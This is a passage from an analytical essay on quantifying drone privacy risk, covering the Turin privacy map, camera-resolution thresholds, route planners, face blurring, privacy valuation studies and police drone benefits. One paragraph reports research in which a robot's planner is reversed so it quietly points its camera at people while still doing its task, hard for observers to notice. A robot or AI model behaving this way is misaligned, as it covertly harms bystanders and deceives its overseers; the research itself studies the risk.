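The accepted manuscript gives churches a raw risk of 3, but the product of the three inputs, 3 × 1 × 2, is 6. The text repeats the inputs, so the mistake is probably in the product. The mistake affects where a drone may fly, because the limit for an ordinary delivery is 5.

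Bassi and colleagues concede that the scores are open to discussion and may change over time. A more basic difficulty is that the scores depend on the activity inside a building and the data somebody might find there, while a camera above a pharmacy can record who goes in but cannot read the prescriptions. The most sensible reading is that the building type is a proxy for what a visit reveals about a person. For example, footage of a recognisable face at a hospital entrance reveals something about that person's health. This reading is closer to Nissenbaum's contextual integrity than anything in the value model, because it makes the privacy risk of recording the same face depend on the setting.

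The ten types do not include homes. The map's lowest colour covers streets, rivers and buildings that raise no particular data protection issue, presumably including the block of flats in the manhunt. The map therefore leaves out the place that the majority in *Kyllo* wanted to protect, whereas the value model counts houses several times.

Streets also get the lowest colour, although a drone can film people best there. If a few hundred demonstrators gathered in a square, their presence would reveal political opinions, which belong to category 3. With the kindergarten's scores for probability and impact, the square would have a raw risk of 12. But the map's scores are based on buildings, so the square keeps the score it has when empty. The value model also failed to register a demonstration.

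### Pixels per metre

The raw risk is the same for every drone. To adapt it to a particular flight, Bassi and colleagues multiply it by a camera factor between 0 and 1, which depends on how much detail the camera can record from where it is. They measure detail in pixels per metre:

*resolution = (h × l) / (d × w)*

Here *h* is the width of the image in pixels, *l* the focal length of the lens, *d* the distance to the person and *w* the width of the camera's chip. A longer lens magnifies the person, and doubling the distance halves the resolution.

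The thresholds come from a 2009 guide by Theia Technologies, a lens manufacturer. The factor is 1 above 200 pixels per metre, where a person is fully recognisable, and 0 below 70, where nobody is recognisable. In between, it is (*resolution* − 70)/130 raised to a power.

The distances at which a drone crosses these thresholds depend on the lens, and the paper describes the camera only as 4K. Assume an image 3,840 pixels wide and a lens equivalent to 26 mm on a traditional film camera, whose frame is 36 mm wide:

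resolution = (3,840 × 26) / (36 × *d*) ≈ 2,773 / *d*

full risk up to 2,773 / 200 ≈ 14 m

no risk beyond 2,773 / 70 ≈ 40 m

Bassi and colleagues report that the hospital's score of 32 falls to 30.13 at an altitude of 15 m and to 23.05 at 25 m. A 26 mm lens cannot produce both figures with a single power, but a 24 mm lens and a power of 0.236 produce them exactly. The wider lens moves the thresholds to about 13 m and 37 m. The calculations below use these values.

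With a power this small, the risk falls slowly at first and then steeply as distance increases. At 25 m the camera records 102 pixels per metre, only a quarter of the way up from the lower threshold to the upper one, yet 72% of the risk remains. Nearly half of the risk disappears in the last few metres. A hospital still scores 10.4 at 36 m, but scores 0 from 37 m. An exponential decline, which is how the paper describes the curve, would instead fall quickly at first and then level off.

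Above 37 m, therefore, a Mavic Pro has a privacy risk score of 0 everywhere in Turin, whatever its mission. This conflicts with a simplified example in the same paper, in which a delivery drone at 50 m may fly over a school but not over a hospital. At 50 m this camera records 51 pixels per metre, so both buildings would score 0. The example would need a longer lens, such as a 48 mm one, which records the same detail from twice as far away. The drone would then have to climb to 73 m before its score reached 0.

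Bassi and colleagues explain the thresholds with a face that is recognisable at 200 pixels and unrecognisable at 10. This example fits the lower threshold but not the upper one. A face is about 15 cm wide, so it spans roughly 10 pixels at 70 pixels per metre, but only 30 at 200 pixels per metre. The drone would have to be about 2 m away for a face to span 200 pixels. The upper threshold may still be reasonable, since people can often recognise someone they know from a small picture.

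The formula also assumes that the person is in a plane facing the camera. A drone directly overhead films the top of a person's head, and to see the face it has to look from the side, usually from farther away. The formula also uses the camera's specifications, but vibration, compression and poor light degrade real images. In *What does a drone see?*, Byrne, Moloney and Quinn (2019) instead describe a way to benchmark the images a camera system captures at different heights. They apply it to two of the systems most common on drones and explain how to plan aerial surveys that contain no personal data. Measurements like theirs could replace the theoretical resolution in the Turin map without changing anything else.

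The camera factor for each spot multiplies only that spot's raw risk, which avoids the value model's product of sums. For example, a clear view of a library can't raise the score of a hospital that is barely in view.

### From scores to no-fly zones

A drone can film places it isn't directly above, so for each cell the software also checks the neighbouring cells. It calculates the drone's distance to each of them and applies the camera factor. The cell's score is the highest result, not the sum, so a drone with three clinics in view scores no worse than a drone with one.

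The result then meets a limit that depends on the mission. It is 5 for a delivery and 30 for an emergency delivery, such as a first-aid kit or medication. Any cell above the limit becomes a no-fly zone. Dividing the hospital's reported scores by 32 gives a camera factor of 0.94 at 15 m and 0.72 at 25 m, which is enough to work out what happens above every type of building:

| Directly above | Score at 15 m | Score at 25 m | Delivery (limit 5) | Emergency (limit 30) |
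|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 30.13 | 23.05 | refused at both | refused at 15 m only |
| Police office, prison, consulate, pharmacy | 15.1 | 11.5 | refused at both | allowed |
| Kindergarten | 11.3 | 8.6 | refused at both | allowed |
| Church, raw risk 3 | 2.8 | 2.2 | allowed | allowed |
| Church, raw risk 6 | 5.6 | 4.3 | refused at 15 m only | allowed |
| University, museum, library | 0.9 | 0.7 | allowed | allowed |

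A delivery drone may fly over a church at either altitude with the printed figure of 3, but with the correct product it may not do so at 15 m and must climb to about 20 m first.

At 15 m, the hospital is the only building that an emergency drone may not cross, though it is a likely destination. Its privacy risk exceeds the limit by 0.13, and the drone would be allowed to cross it at 15.2 m. Bassi and colleagues report that the emergency map has a few no-fly zones at 15 m and none at 25 m. A limit of 31 would have removed the zones at 15 m too.

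For ordinary deliveries, the exact raw score matters little once it is well above the limit, because so much of the risk disappears just before 37 m that the no-fly zones all end at nearly the same distance. For a drone flying at 15 m, the zone extends about 33 m beyond the walls of a hospital, which has a raw score of 32, and about 32 m beyond those of a kindergarten, which has a score of 12. If an expert raised the kindergarten's score to 24, its zone would grow by only about a metre. Scores near the limit matter more, since raising a building from 5 to 6 could close the airspace above it.

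In the last step, the software plans the route with an algorithm called RRT*, short for optimal rapidly-exploring random tree. The algorithm grows a tree of paths from the starting position by picking random points on the map and connecting each one to a nearby branch, discarding any connection that crosses a no-fly zone or an obstacle. Whenever a new point offers a shorter way to an existing one, the algorithm rewires the tree to use it. With enough points, the branch that reaches the destination comes close to the shortest permitted route.

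Once the no-fly zones are in place, the planner no longer uses the scores. It ranks a route through cells that score 4.9 equally with a route of the same length through cells that score 0, and it chooses the route through the 4.9 cells if that one is even slightly shorter. A delivery drone will therefore fly along the edge of a no-fly zone whenever that shortens its route.

Property owners could draw the zones themselves. *Building a Framework to Protect Your Privacy from Drones* (Cameron, 2018) describes a proposal by Peter Blank, Sabrina Kirrane and Sarah Spiekermann, researchers at the Vienna University of Economics and Business. Owners prove their identity, enter their property on a website and state what they permit above it. Someone checks the entry, and the software simplifies the outline so it can test routes quickly. The software releases a flight path to the drone only if the path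 crosses no restricted area.

This avoids scores and protects homes, which the Turin map leaves out. But only people with a legal title to property can register, so the tenants in the manhunt's block of flats would depend on their landlord to do it. *FlyMeThrough* (2025), a project on mapping the inside of buildings with cheap drones, gives tenants a role. Its guidelines call for working with the building's managers and tenants to list places the drone must not enter, such as private units and toilets. They also recommend flying outside busy hours and publishing the schedule at least 48 hours ahead so that people can leave or opt out.

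### Private areas as a cost

If enough owners register, or enough buildings exceed the limit, there may be no permitted route left. In *Advanced Algorithms for Autonomous Guidance of Solar-powered UAVs* (unmanned aerial vehicles, or drones), Li (2024) gives this as the reason for forbidding only the worst areas and penalizing routes through the rest. Li's example is a parcel delivery past homes, military land and critical infrastructure.

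Each private region *j* has a centre and two distances, *c₁* and *c₂*. Within *c₁* of the centre the risk *F* is 1 and the drone may not enter. Beyond *c₂* it is 0. Between the two it falls in a straight line:

*Fⱼ = (c₂ − E) / (c₂ − c₁)*

where *E* is the distance from the drone to the centre. The total cost of a flight adds up the risk from every region over the whole flight time:

*total risk = Σⱼ ∫ Fⱼ dt*

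Suppose *c₁* is 10 m and *c₂* is 50 m. A drone that passes a house at 20 m has a risk of (50 − 20)/40 = 0.75, and if it takes 4 seconds to pass, the accumulated risk is 3. A detour at 40 m has a risk of 0.25. Even if it takes 8 seconds, the accumulated risk is only 2, so the planner chooses the detour.

Unlike the value model and the Turin map, this formula includes time directly. A drone that hovered 40 m from the house for an hour would have a cost of 900. The measure could therefore distinguish a constant patrol from a brief search, at least within one flight.

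Li finds the route by dynamic programming. The algorithm divides the flight into short steps of equal length and works backwards from the destination. For each position, it stores the lowest total risk of flying from there to the destination. At each earlier position, it then only has to compare the possible next steps, adding the risk of each step to the stored total for the place it leads to. The drone flies at top speed throughout, and the algorithm also chooses how many steps to take.

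In a two-dimensional simulation, Li compared this planner with three others. The first steers around obstacles as it meets them, the second is A*, a standard search for the shortest path on a grid, and the third is the basic version of the random-tree method used in Turin. All four avoided the forbidden areas. The privacy-aware route had about 16% less total risk than the others and kept a greater average distance from the private regions. The method also worked in a three-dimensional simulation, with the drone between 3 m and 20 m up, but Li did not compare it with the other planners there.

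The privacy-aware planner was bound to do well in this comparison, since it was the only one designed to reduce the total risk. The 16% figure measures how much risk could be avoided on one invented map. A small detour might remove nearly all the risk on a map with a single house, but hardly any in a dense city. Li also assumes that the whole map is known in advance and suggests planning the route before take-off.

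Unlike the Turin map, this formula accounts for time, but it ignores the camera and the type of building. A drone with a telephoto lens gets the same privacy risk as one with no camera. All regions use the same two distances, so a hospital and a garden shed count equally. It would be easy to combine the two approaches by multiplying each region's risk by its raw score from Turin and replacing the straight line with the camera factor. The planner would work the same way, because nothing in the algorithm is specific to privacy. Li later adapts the approach to guide solar-powered drones, using energy in place of privacy risk.

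The same flexibility allows misuse. *Robots as AI Double Agents* (Shome, Kingston and Kavraki, 2023) studies robots with a movable camera, such as a mechanical arm that works across a table from people. The planner multiplies the length of a path segment by a weight *w* if the camera sees a private region from it and divides the length by *w* if it does not. With a weight of 2, a metre with the region in view counts as 2 m and a metre with it out of view counts as 0.5 m, so the robot will travel up to 4 m without filming the region to avoid 1 m of filming it. In general, this ratio is *w*².

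Shome and colleagues also reversed the rule, so that the planner favored segments with a view of people. In their simulations, the robot still did its job, sometimes with only a slightly longer path, but it pointed its camera at the people around it. An observer would find this hard to notice. An operator could also misuse a privacy risk map to find and film the most sensitive buildings in a city. Forbidden areas give some protection, as long as the operator cannot edit them.

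By 2026, privacy had become a standard item in fleet planning. *LLM-Enabled UAV Dispatch* (Han, Quan and colleagues, 2026) surveys ways to assign drones to tasks and gives a general formula for the objective. The formula adds terms for mission time, energy, delay, safety risk, communication cost and privacy leakage, and subtracts a term for quality of service. Each term has a weight, which the survey does not specify.

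In this formula, the safety risk depends on the drones' paths. Privacy leakage depends on which drone does which task, how the fleet divides its resources and how the drones cooperate, but not on the paths. If the formula is taken literally, sending a drone around a hospital instead of over it would not change the privacy term. The term seems to describe data leaking out of the system, not the filming of people below.

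### Detecting bystanders and blurring images

Rerouting reduces the chance that a drone films someone. Other systems accept that drones will film people, and reduce the chance that the footage identifies them. Pillai, Suresh and colleagues (2024), in *Privadome*, argue that delivery drones will inevitably film people because they need video to avoid obstacles. They cite a US survey in which 88% of participants were concerned that delivery drones would record them and that companies would use the footage for marketing.

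The first of Privadome's two parts shows people which drones have them in view. A city authority has the position and direction of every delivery drone and the focal length and chip size of its camera, much the same camera data that the Turin formula needs. A phone app has its owner's location. The phone and the authority's server jointly calculate whether the owner is in any camera's field of view, using secure multiparty computation, a cryptographic technique that lets two parties calculate a result without showing each other their inputs. The authority doesn't learn where the person is, and the person doesn't receive the positions of all the drones. With 1,000 drones over a city, each query uses up to 6.59 MB of mobile data.

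The second part lets the person ask those drones what they did with the footage. Software on the drone checks that other programs receive the video only after it has been sanitised, for example by blurring faces. Trusted hardware, which the operator cannot easily tamper with, then backs up a record of this. People can report a drone that gives no satisfactory answer.

In the risk formula, blurring multiplies the probability of a violation by the chance that the blurring fails. *Real-Time Privacy Preservation for Robot Visual Perception* (2025) reports such a chance for a method that hides sensitive objects in a robot's video. The method calculates the probability that privacy holds for a whole operation. The user sets a minimum for this probability, 0.80 in the experiments, and a robot doing housework in a private home achieved 0.81. The average success ratio was 0.97 across videos of different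 lengths and 0.94 across privacy rules of different complexity.

If a drone over the Turin hospital had the same guarantee of 0.81, the risk at 15 m would fall from 30.13 to 30.13 × 0.19 = 5.7, which is still too high for an ordinary delivery. At 25 m it would fall to 4.4, and the delivery could go ahead. These figures are illustrative, because hiding objects in a living room is a different task from blurring small faces seen from the air. A guarantee of 0.81 also permits a failure in roughly one operation out of five, which is a lot for a drone that makes dozens of trips a day.

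Privadome does not supply such a probability. It checks whether the sanitising step ran, but a blurring program can run and still miss a face. It also covers only registered delivery drones whose operators cooperate. Pillai and colleagues acknowledge that rogue drones need other remedies. Police drones pose a separate problem, because blurring every person they found would defeat the purpose of the manhunt.

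### What resolution leaves out

The Turin map covers one camera and one activity, data collection. Bassi and colleagues left out the drone's other sensors because they thought these had no bearing on the assessment. That may be right for a Mavic Pro, but *Drones/UAVs and Remote Sensing*, a text on data protection in humanitarian work, attributes the privacy issue with drones in general to their equipment. It lists microphones, thermal imaging and devices that intercept wireless signals alongside high-resolution cameras.

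Resolution can be a misleading measure of the privacy risk from an infrared camera. One with images 640 pixels wide and the same field of view as the Mavic's camera records fewer than 70 pixels per metre beyond about 6 m, so the Turin formula would rate it harmless at nearly any altitude the police might use. The formula would therefore reverse the value model's ranking of infrared and ordinary cameras. It also depends on the kind of resolution threshold that Justice Scalia rejected in *Kyllo*.

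The formula doesn't account for sound, because pixels per metre don't measure what a microphone picks up. In their introduction, Bassi and colleagues mention a couple talking on a terrace whose conversation reaches a passing drone's sensors. The model would not include that conversation in its estimate of privacy risk.

The model also overestimates the drone's distance from the couple on the terrace, because it treats altitude as vertical distance from people, as if everyone were on the ground. If the terrace is 15 m above the street, a drone at 37 m is only 22 m above the couple. The camera factor at that distance is about 0.78, but the map uses 0. Bassi and colleagues plan to extend the map to three dimensions, which would correct this.

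Such extensions don't help when people are recognisable without their faces. Under the GDPR, data are personal if they relate to someone who can be identified directly or indirectly, and the law's examples include location data. A figure ten pixels tall who leaves the same front door at seven every morning is almost certainly the person who lives there. Shome and colleagues cite research in which individuals were identified from their movements alone. The paper on Turin quotes the full legal definition but sets the risk to zero below 70 pixels per metre, even though indirect identification is still possible below that resolution.

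Habits become visible only when someone puts several recordings together. The Turin map scores consequences such as identity theft and discrimination, which happen long after the flight, but it calculates exposure one position at a time. The EU's data protection authorities warned in the Article 29 Working Party's *Opinion 01/2015 on Privacy and Data Protection Issues* (2015) that linked drones can collect a wide variety of information over large areas and for long periods, even without a direct line of sight. A hundred blurry flights over a district may reveal more about its residents than one sharp photograph, even though each flight would score zero.

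The map also leaves out the chilling effect a drone may have on people who see it and don't know what it is doing. The Article 29 Working Party observed that drones are hard to see from the ground, and that even when people see one, it is hard to know what equipment it carries, who is collecting data and why. Flying higher lowers the score in Turin but makes both problems worse. Someone looking up at a drone 40 m away can't tell whether it has a 24 mm lens, which is harmless at that distance according to the model, or a telephoto lens that could make the label on a bottle legible.

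There is a case for leaving such reactions out. Sella-Villa (2021) criticises attempts to base privacy law on the fears and emotions that drones arouse, and wants the debate to focus on either limiting the data drones capture or changing American privacy doctrine. By that standard the Turin map measures the right thing, if imperfectly. Bassi and colleagues distinguish data protection from privacy and leave privacy for later work, so their map shows data protection risk. An operator who used it as the privacy term in a governor would have to account separately for the people who stayed away from the park.

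## Where the values for severity and benefit come from

Bassi and colleagues chose the impact score of 4 for a hospital in Turin, and Philpott and colleagues chose the benefit score of 5 for a police search. A designer who wants a firmer basis for such scores can ask the public how much a flight would worry them, estimate what people would pay to avoid it, look up what courts award for violations of privacy, or consult experts. Researchers and judges have produced figures of all four kinds, but few concern a drone and a bystander.

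### Surveys of concern

Opinion surveys record how people feel about a described use of drones, and the answers vary greatly with the use. Security Magazine (2013) reported a US survey in which 88% of the public supported drones for search and rescue, 63% for fighting crime and 43% for routine, everyday flights. *Moving beyond privacy and airspace safety* (Dolata and Schwabe, 2023) reviews the research on police drones. About 70% of American respondents in one study supported using drones to track fleeing suspects, but routine patrols and the monitoring of protests were contentious. In general, people accept drones that respond to a crime or a genuine suspicion more readily than drones that keep watch to prevent crime.

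This is how the manhunt differs from the constant patrol, yet the value model gives both the same expected violation. A survey can therefore capture an aspect of severity that the model's ten factors miss.

PytlikZillig, Walther and colleagues (2019), in *Public Opinions of Unmanned Aerial Technologies in 2014 to 2019*, ran survey experiments with more than 7,000 Americans, randomly varying the drone's purpose, operator, level of autonomy and what the survey called it. Purpose explained nearly 7% of the variation in support, with weather and environmental uses the most popular and security the least. Trust in the drones, their operators and the regulators explained about 32%. This makes it hard to score the severity of a particular flight from public concern, because a police scandal could raise concern about a drone that films exactly what it filmed the week before. Some of the extra concern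 may be justified, since a police force that people distrust may also be more likely to misuse the footage, but that part belongs in the probability term.

Respondents supported government drones more than company drones but trusted the companies slightly more, so the ranking of operators depends on whether the survey asks about support or trust. They also supported autonomous drones slightly more than manually flown ones, whereas the value model adds a penalty for autonomy.

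Men were somewhat more supportive than women. In *Public Perception of UAS Privacy Concerns*, Rice, Tamilselvan and colleagues (2018) found that women's and men's privacy concerns differed in all four of their studies, which had 1,067 participants and covered a wide range of missions.

Politics has a less consistent effect. Conservatives tend to favour police drones, as 63% did in a Cato Institute survey, compared with 59% of all Americans. Yet when PytlikZillig and colleagues asked people to list their concerns in their own words, those who mentioned privacy leaned more towards the Republican party than those who didn't. Party made little difference in a Vanderbilt University (2024) survey, where 53% of Republicans and 52% of Democrats opposed legislation to expand drone delivery. An adjustment for politics that suited police drones would therefore be wrong for delivery drones.

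Most of these answers come from people imagining a drone. Dolata and Schwabe instead used a simulated bank robbery during police training, with a real drone, then interviewed the 52 participants in groups. The participants worried about privacy and air safety, but also about whether the police were using the drone fairly. A questionnaire limited to privacy and safety would not have recorded this last concern.

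Researchers now also have to check that a person wrote the answers. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a survey about drones and privacy to measure how often respondents use language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They flagged respondents who both copied survey text and pasted in text from elsewhere, who pasted text into every open question, or who admitted using AI. In the basic version of the survey, they flagged 8% of respondents on Prolific, a recruitment platform for academic studies, and 83.7% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk.

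The flagged respondents were more comfortable with drones capturing their image in private spaces such as bedrooms, and less likely to support strict rules for the data. A contaminated survey would therefore make filming people at home look less serious than it is. Xu and Malkin can't tell whether language models chose these answers or the respondents clicked carelessly. Carelessness is plausible, because only 67% of the flagged respondents passed a simple comprehension question, compared with 91% of the others. Careless answers were also a problem before chatbots. In 2018, two basic attention checks removed 47% of the participants PytlikZillig and colleagues had recruited.

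### What people would pay and what they would accept

Surveys measure concern without a unit, so they can't show whether one flight is twice as bad as another. Economists can measure the value of privacy in money, and they do so in two ways. Willingness to pay is the most a person would spend to keep something private, and willingness to accept is the least they would take to give it up. If people had a settled value for a small amount of privacy, the two figures would be close.

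In a field experiment at a mall near Pittsburgh, *What Is Privacy Worth?* (Acquisti, John and Loewenstein, 2013) compared how much money people would accept to give up privacy with how much they would pay to gain it. The researchers randomly gave shoppers either a $10 gift card whose purchases would stay anonymous or a $12 card whose purchases the researchers could link to their names, then let them swap. About 52% of the shoppers with the $10 card kept it, turning down $2 for their purchase data. Only about 10% of those with the $12 card gave up $2 to become anonymous. Because the cards were assigned at random, the two groups should have valued anonymity about equally.

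Two other groups simply chose between the cards. When the researchers offered the anonymous card first, 42% of shoppers chose it, compared with 27% when they offered it second.

Winegar and Sunstein (2019), in *How Much Is Data Privacy Worth?*, found a much wider gap in a survey of 2,416 Americans. The median respondent would pay $5 a month to keep personal data private but would demand $80 to allow access to them. That is sixteen times as much, while the ratio for other goods is often about two. For a block of flats with 200 residents, the totals would be $1,000 and $16,000. The survey wasn't about drones, but its two questions could lead to opposite decisions about their use. A police search worth $10,000 to the public would be justified under the first total but not the second.

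Asking residents what they would pay for privacy assumes that the drone may film them unless they pay to prevent it, while asking what they would accept to give it up assumes that the drone may not film them unless its operator pays for their permission. The residents in the manhunt never agreed to anything, which favours the second question. But respondents can name an enormous sum when the money is hypothetical. Income limits willingness to pay, so a route planner that used it as the cost of privacy would tend to send drones over poor neighbourhoods.

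Tomaino, Wertenbroch and Walters (2023), in *Intransitivity of Consumer Preferences for Privacy*, found that people put a lower value on their data when they barter it for goods than when they sell it for money. Someone might therefore give up her data for an app, refuse to sell it for $10, and yet prefer $10 to the app. Economists call such circular preferences intransitive. No single price for her data fits all three choices, so measuring her preferences more carefully won't produce one.

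People may also avoid learning what they are giving up. Participants in the experiment in *Privacy and Information Avoidance* were willing to pay nearly an hour's wages to keep their Facebook profiles private. But when they were offered a 50-cent bonus and had to click to see its consequences for their privacy, 58% did not click, and only 40% kept their profiles private. This avoidance disappeared when the trade-off was between two sums of money. The low price that people accept for their privacy in such a setting therefore partly reflects their choice not to learn the consequences.

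#### A price for privacy in drone delivery

*Drone delivery and the value of customer privacy* (Berke, Ding and colleagues, 2023) put a price on privacy for drone deliveries. US safety rules require drones to broadcast their location, so a stranger can follow one from a pharmacy to a customer's door and guess what the customer bought. A drone can hide which customer bought from which shop by collecting several orders before delivering any. In a discrete choice experiment, the researchers asked 3,715 people on Prolific to choose repeatedly between a van and a drone, with different fees, waiting times and levels of privacy.

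When the fee and the wait were the same and the drone offered no privacy, people chose the van more than 80% of the time. When the drone did offer privacy, they chose the van and the drone about equally often.

A statistical model then estimated how much each feature added to or subtracted from the appeal of an option. For take-out food, privacy added 1.251 and every dollar on the drone's fee subtracted 0.681. Dividing one by the other gives the fee that would exactly cancel the appeal of privacy:

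value of privacy = 1.251 / 0.681 ≈ $1.84

The same calculation gives $2.09 for groceries, $2.27 for liquor and $4.43 for prescription medicines. These values apply to the model's reference group, people aged 35 to 54 who are not men. With the paper's adjustments for gender and age, privacy for take-out food is worth about $1.41 to a man in that age group and $2.63 to a woman under 35.

The ordering is more reliable than the amounts. Berke and colleagues warn that nobody paid, and that their survey explained the privacy risk just before people chose, which may have made the risk seem more important. They collected the answers in August and September 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, so chatbots are unlikely to have written them.

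The main difficulty with using these prices in an ethical governor is that they cover the customer's privacy, and nobody asked the neighbours whose gardens lie under the route about theirs. The private option may even be worse for the neighbours if collecting several orders makes the drone fly farther.

### What courts award

Courts put a price on a privacy violation after it has happened and for a particular person. The GDPR entitles people to compensation for non-material damage, such as distress or loss of control over their data. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a breach of the rules is not enough by itself. The claimant has to show some damage, although it need not be serious. Recent awards and suggested amounts vary widely:

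- **About €100:** Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested this amount in November 2024 for the mere loss of control over data that strangers had collected from Facebook and published.
- **€400:** The EU's General Court awarded this in *Bindl v Commission* in January 2025, after a European Commission website caused a visitor's IP address to reach Meta in the United States.
- **€5,000:** A regional court in Leipzig awarded this at first instance in July 2025 to a Facebook user whom Meta had tracked across other companies' websites and apps.
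- **€15,000:** A labour court of appeal in Hamm awarded this in May 2025 to an employee whose employer had filmed him at work for 22 months.

None of these cases involved a drone, but the Hamm case involved cameras. If the employee worked eight hours a day on 20 days a month, he received about €4.26 for each hour of filming. At that rate, ten minutes would be worth 71 cents. No judge would calculate damages this way, since ten minutes outside a bedroom window may be worse than a month on a factory floor. An expected-cost model still needs a rule for adjusting an award to the length of a flight, and the awards don't include one.

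Damages are in one respect more stable than survey answers, because judges have to give reasons and higher courts correct them. But they cover only the violations that somebody noticed, took to court and could prove. In July 2025 a court dismissed a suit over the drone programme of Sonoma County, California, because the complaint did not allege how the programme had affected the plaintiff. A designer who built a severity scale from court awards would have to enter zero for this case, even though the court had not found the flights harmless. The German Facebook users were in a stronger position because losing control over their data counted as damage even without further consequences.

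The dismissal also shows why court records are likely to undercount drone violations in particular. A person who saw a drone over the fence seldom has evidence of it, unlike someone who finds their telephone number in a leaked file.

### Expert scores

Experts can score any flight, including one that no survey or court has considered. This makes them the easiest source to use, which is why both the value model and the Turin map depend on them. They may also recognise harms that the public overlooks, such as people being identified from their movements alone.

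An expert's score could measure the harm itself, the legal sensitivity of the data or a guess about how residents would feel, and a single digit doesn't show which. Bassi and colleagues scored the sensitivity of data by legal category, so their scores should vary little between experts. Philpott and colleagues scored a general impression of the setting, which leaves much more room for disagreement.

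Designers could test this by having several people score the same flights separately. In a similar exercise by Xu and Malkin, two researchers rated survey answers on five-point scales. Their agreement was measured with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.63 for polish and only 0.47 for level of detail. The level of detail in a short text is presumably easier to judge than the severity of filming a stranger's home, so a severity score from one expert deserves little confidence.

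### One garden

Suppose a drone hovers beside a suburban garden for ten minutes at a height of 25 m and films a woman who is sunbathing. No source prices exactly this event, but a designer might borrow any of the following figures:

| Source | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Survey, Cato Institute | 54% | Share of Americans concerned that police drones may invade their privacy |
| Choice experiment, Berke and colleagues | $1.84 to $4.43 per delivery | A customer's interest in hiding a purchase |
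| Willingness to pay, Winegar and Sunstein | $5 a month | The cost of keeping personal data private |
| Willingness to accept, Winegar and Sunstein | $80 | The price of allowing access to personal data |
| German Federal Court of Justice | about €100 | Loss of control over leaked data |
| Hamm award, shared out by time | €0.71 | Ten minutes of filming at work |
| Value model, as for the hobbyist | 9 out of 12 | Expert severity score for a flight in the suburb |
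| Turin map | lowest risk class | Legal sensitivity of the building, with homes left out |

The amounts of money alone differ by a factor of more than 100. Random error explains little of this, so averaging the figures would not give a designer a more accurate value. The figures measure different things for different people. A customer is paying for a service she wants, whereas the woman in the garden wants nothing from the drone. The Facebook users received a single payment for a permanent loss of control, and the employee received one for almost two years of filming. The two expert methods give different results because only the value model counts homes.

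Better measurement could remove part of the spread. Researchers could run a choice experiment with residents instead of customers, offering them streets with different numbers of flights, different cameras and different reductions in local tax. This would at least put a price on drone filming for the people it affects. Residents would still name a higher sum if the researchers treated filming as something the operator must buy, and somebody would have to decide whether that is the fair way to ask. Whether money is the right measure at all is a separate question.

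### Approval ratings

Estimates of benefit have a weaker basis than estimates of severity. Philpott and colleagues assigned their 1-to-5 scores by type of mission, and opinion polls might replace these scores. GrowSF's *72% of Voters Back Police Drones and Cameras* (2026) reports that, in a July 2026 poll of 662 San Francisco voters, 72% supported police use of drones and cameras after an emergency call and 67% supported using drones against illegal dumping. GrowSF is an advocacy group, and the first question combined drones with cameras, so support for drones alone may be higher or lower than 72%.

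*Intricate and Multifaceted Socio-Ethical Dilemmas Facing the Development of Drone Technology* (2025) gives approval scores for eleven uses, which appear to be on a ten-point scale:

| Use | Score | Use | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster management | 8.87 | Hobby | 7.13 |
| Agriculture | 8.78 | Civil protection | 6.65 |
| Research | 8.70 | Medical purposes | 6.61 |
| Photos, videos and films | 8.04 | Energy supply | 6.13 |
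| Military purposes | 7.91 | Passenger transport | 5.22 |
| Parcel delivery | 7.74 | | |

The study presents these scores as levels of public approval, but its respondents were 23 scientists at one robotics research centre in Saudi Arabia, who predicted how far the public would approve of each use. They predicted more approval for hobby flying than for civil protection and medical flights, whereas Dolata and Schwabe's review reports that surveys of the public found more acceptance of public safety drones than of recreational ones. Parcel delivery received 7.74, but only 13% of the Americans in Vanderbilt University's poll supported expanding it and 51% opposed it. The countries and the questions differ, so this isn't a strict test of the scientists' predictions. Even so, the scores are not suitable for use in a governor as a measure of public opinion, let alone of benefit.

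Accurate approval ratings would still be the wrong input, because people who approve or disapprove of a drone have already taken its drawbacks into account. In the Cato Institute's survey, 59% supported police drones and 54% were concerned about their privacy, so at least 13% supported the drones despite this concern. If a model uses approval as the benefit and then compares it with the expected violation, it counts the loss of privacy twice. For example, a mission with a benefit of 5 and a privacy loss of 3 should pass. But if approval equals the benefit minus the loss, the governor receives a benefit score of 2, compares it with 3 and refuses the mission.

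People also approve of a type of mission rather than what a particular flight achieves. The 88% who supported search and rescue in 2013 were presumably thinking of drones that find people, but they would give the same answer about a drone that arrives after the rescue team has found the missing walker.

### The difference a drone makes

A better estimate compares what happens with the drone to what would have happened otherwise:

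*benefit = expected outcome with the drone − expected outcome without it*

Economists call the second term the counterfactual. It matters in the manhunt because the police would look for the suspect whether or not they had a drone. Suppose the officers surrounding the block have an 80% chance of catching him without the drone, and its infrared camera raises this to 90%. The drone adds 10 percentage points. If the score of 5 represents the value of catching a murderer, the drone's expected benefit is 0.10 × 5 = 0.5, far below the expected violation of 4.6.

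The value model multiplies the severity of the violation by its probability but counts the benefit in full, as if the search were certain to succeed with the drone and certain to fail without it. If the benefit were also weighted by probability, the drone would have to raise the chance of an arrest by 92 percentage points (4.6 / 5 = 0.92) for the flight to pass. Most of the benefit score therefore came from the importance of the crime, not from anything the drone added. This doesn't prove that the flight is wrong, because nobody set the two scales with such a comparison in mind.

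The best place to look for real evidence is a practice American police call "drone as first responder". The Criminal Justice Technology Testing and Evaluation Center's *Drone as First Responder* explains that a force places drones around a community in advance and launches them from a command centre in response to calls. According to EFF, a digital rights group, US regulators granted 976 waivers for such programmes between 2018 and April 2025, and more than that in the next ten months.

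#### Speed

The University of South Carolina's *Early research on drones used as first responders reveals potential* describes what it calls the first randomised controlled trial of these drones. Scott Mourtgos, a criminologist and former police officer, ran the trial with the police in Montgomery County, Maryland, from December 2025 to April 2026. Across 652 deployments, the drones' median arrival time was 4.6 minutes after the call, compared with 12.3 minutes for patrol officers. When the police sent both, the drone arrived first nearly 74% of the time. In 19.5% of deployments, the pilot decided that no officer needed to attend.

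The difference of 7.7 minutes is between a drone's arrival and an officer's. It doesn't measure the benefit, because a drone can't arrest a burglar or stop someone bleeding. Measuring the benefit requires comparing calls with a drone to similar calls without one. Randomisation makes that comparison possible, but the university's account doesn't include the result. Part of the gain in speed may also come from the county's drone pilots hearing emergency calls live, which lets them launch before a dispatcher has processed the call. Patrol officers who heard the same calls might also arrive sooner.

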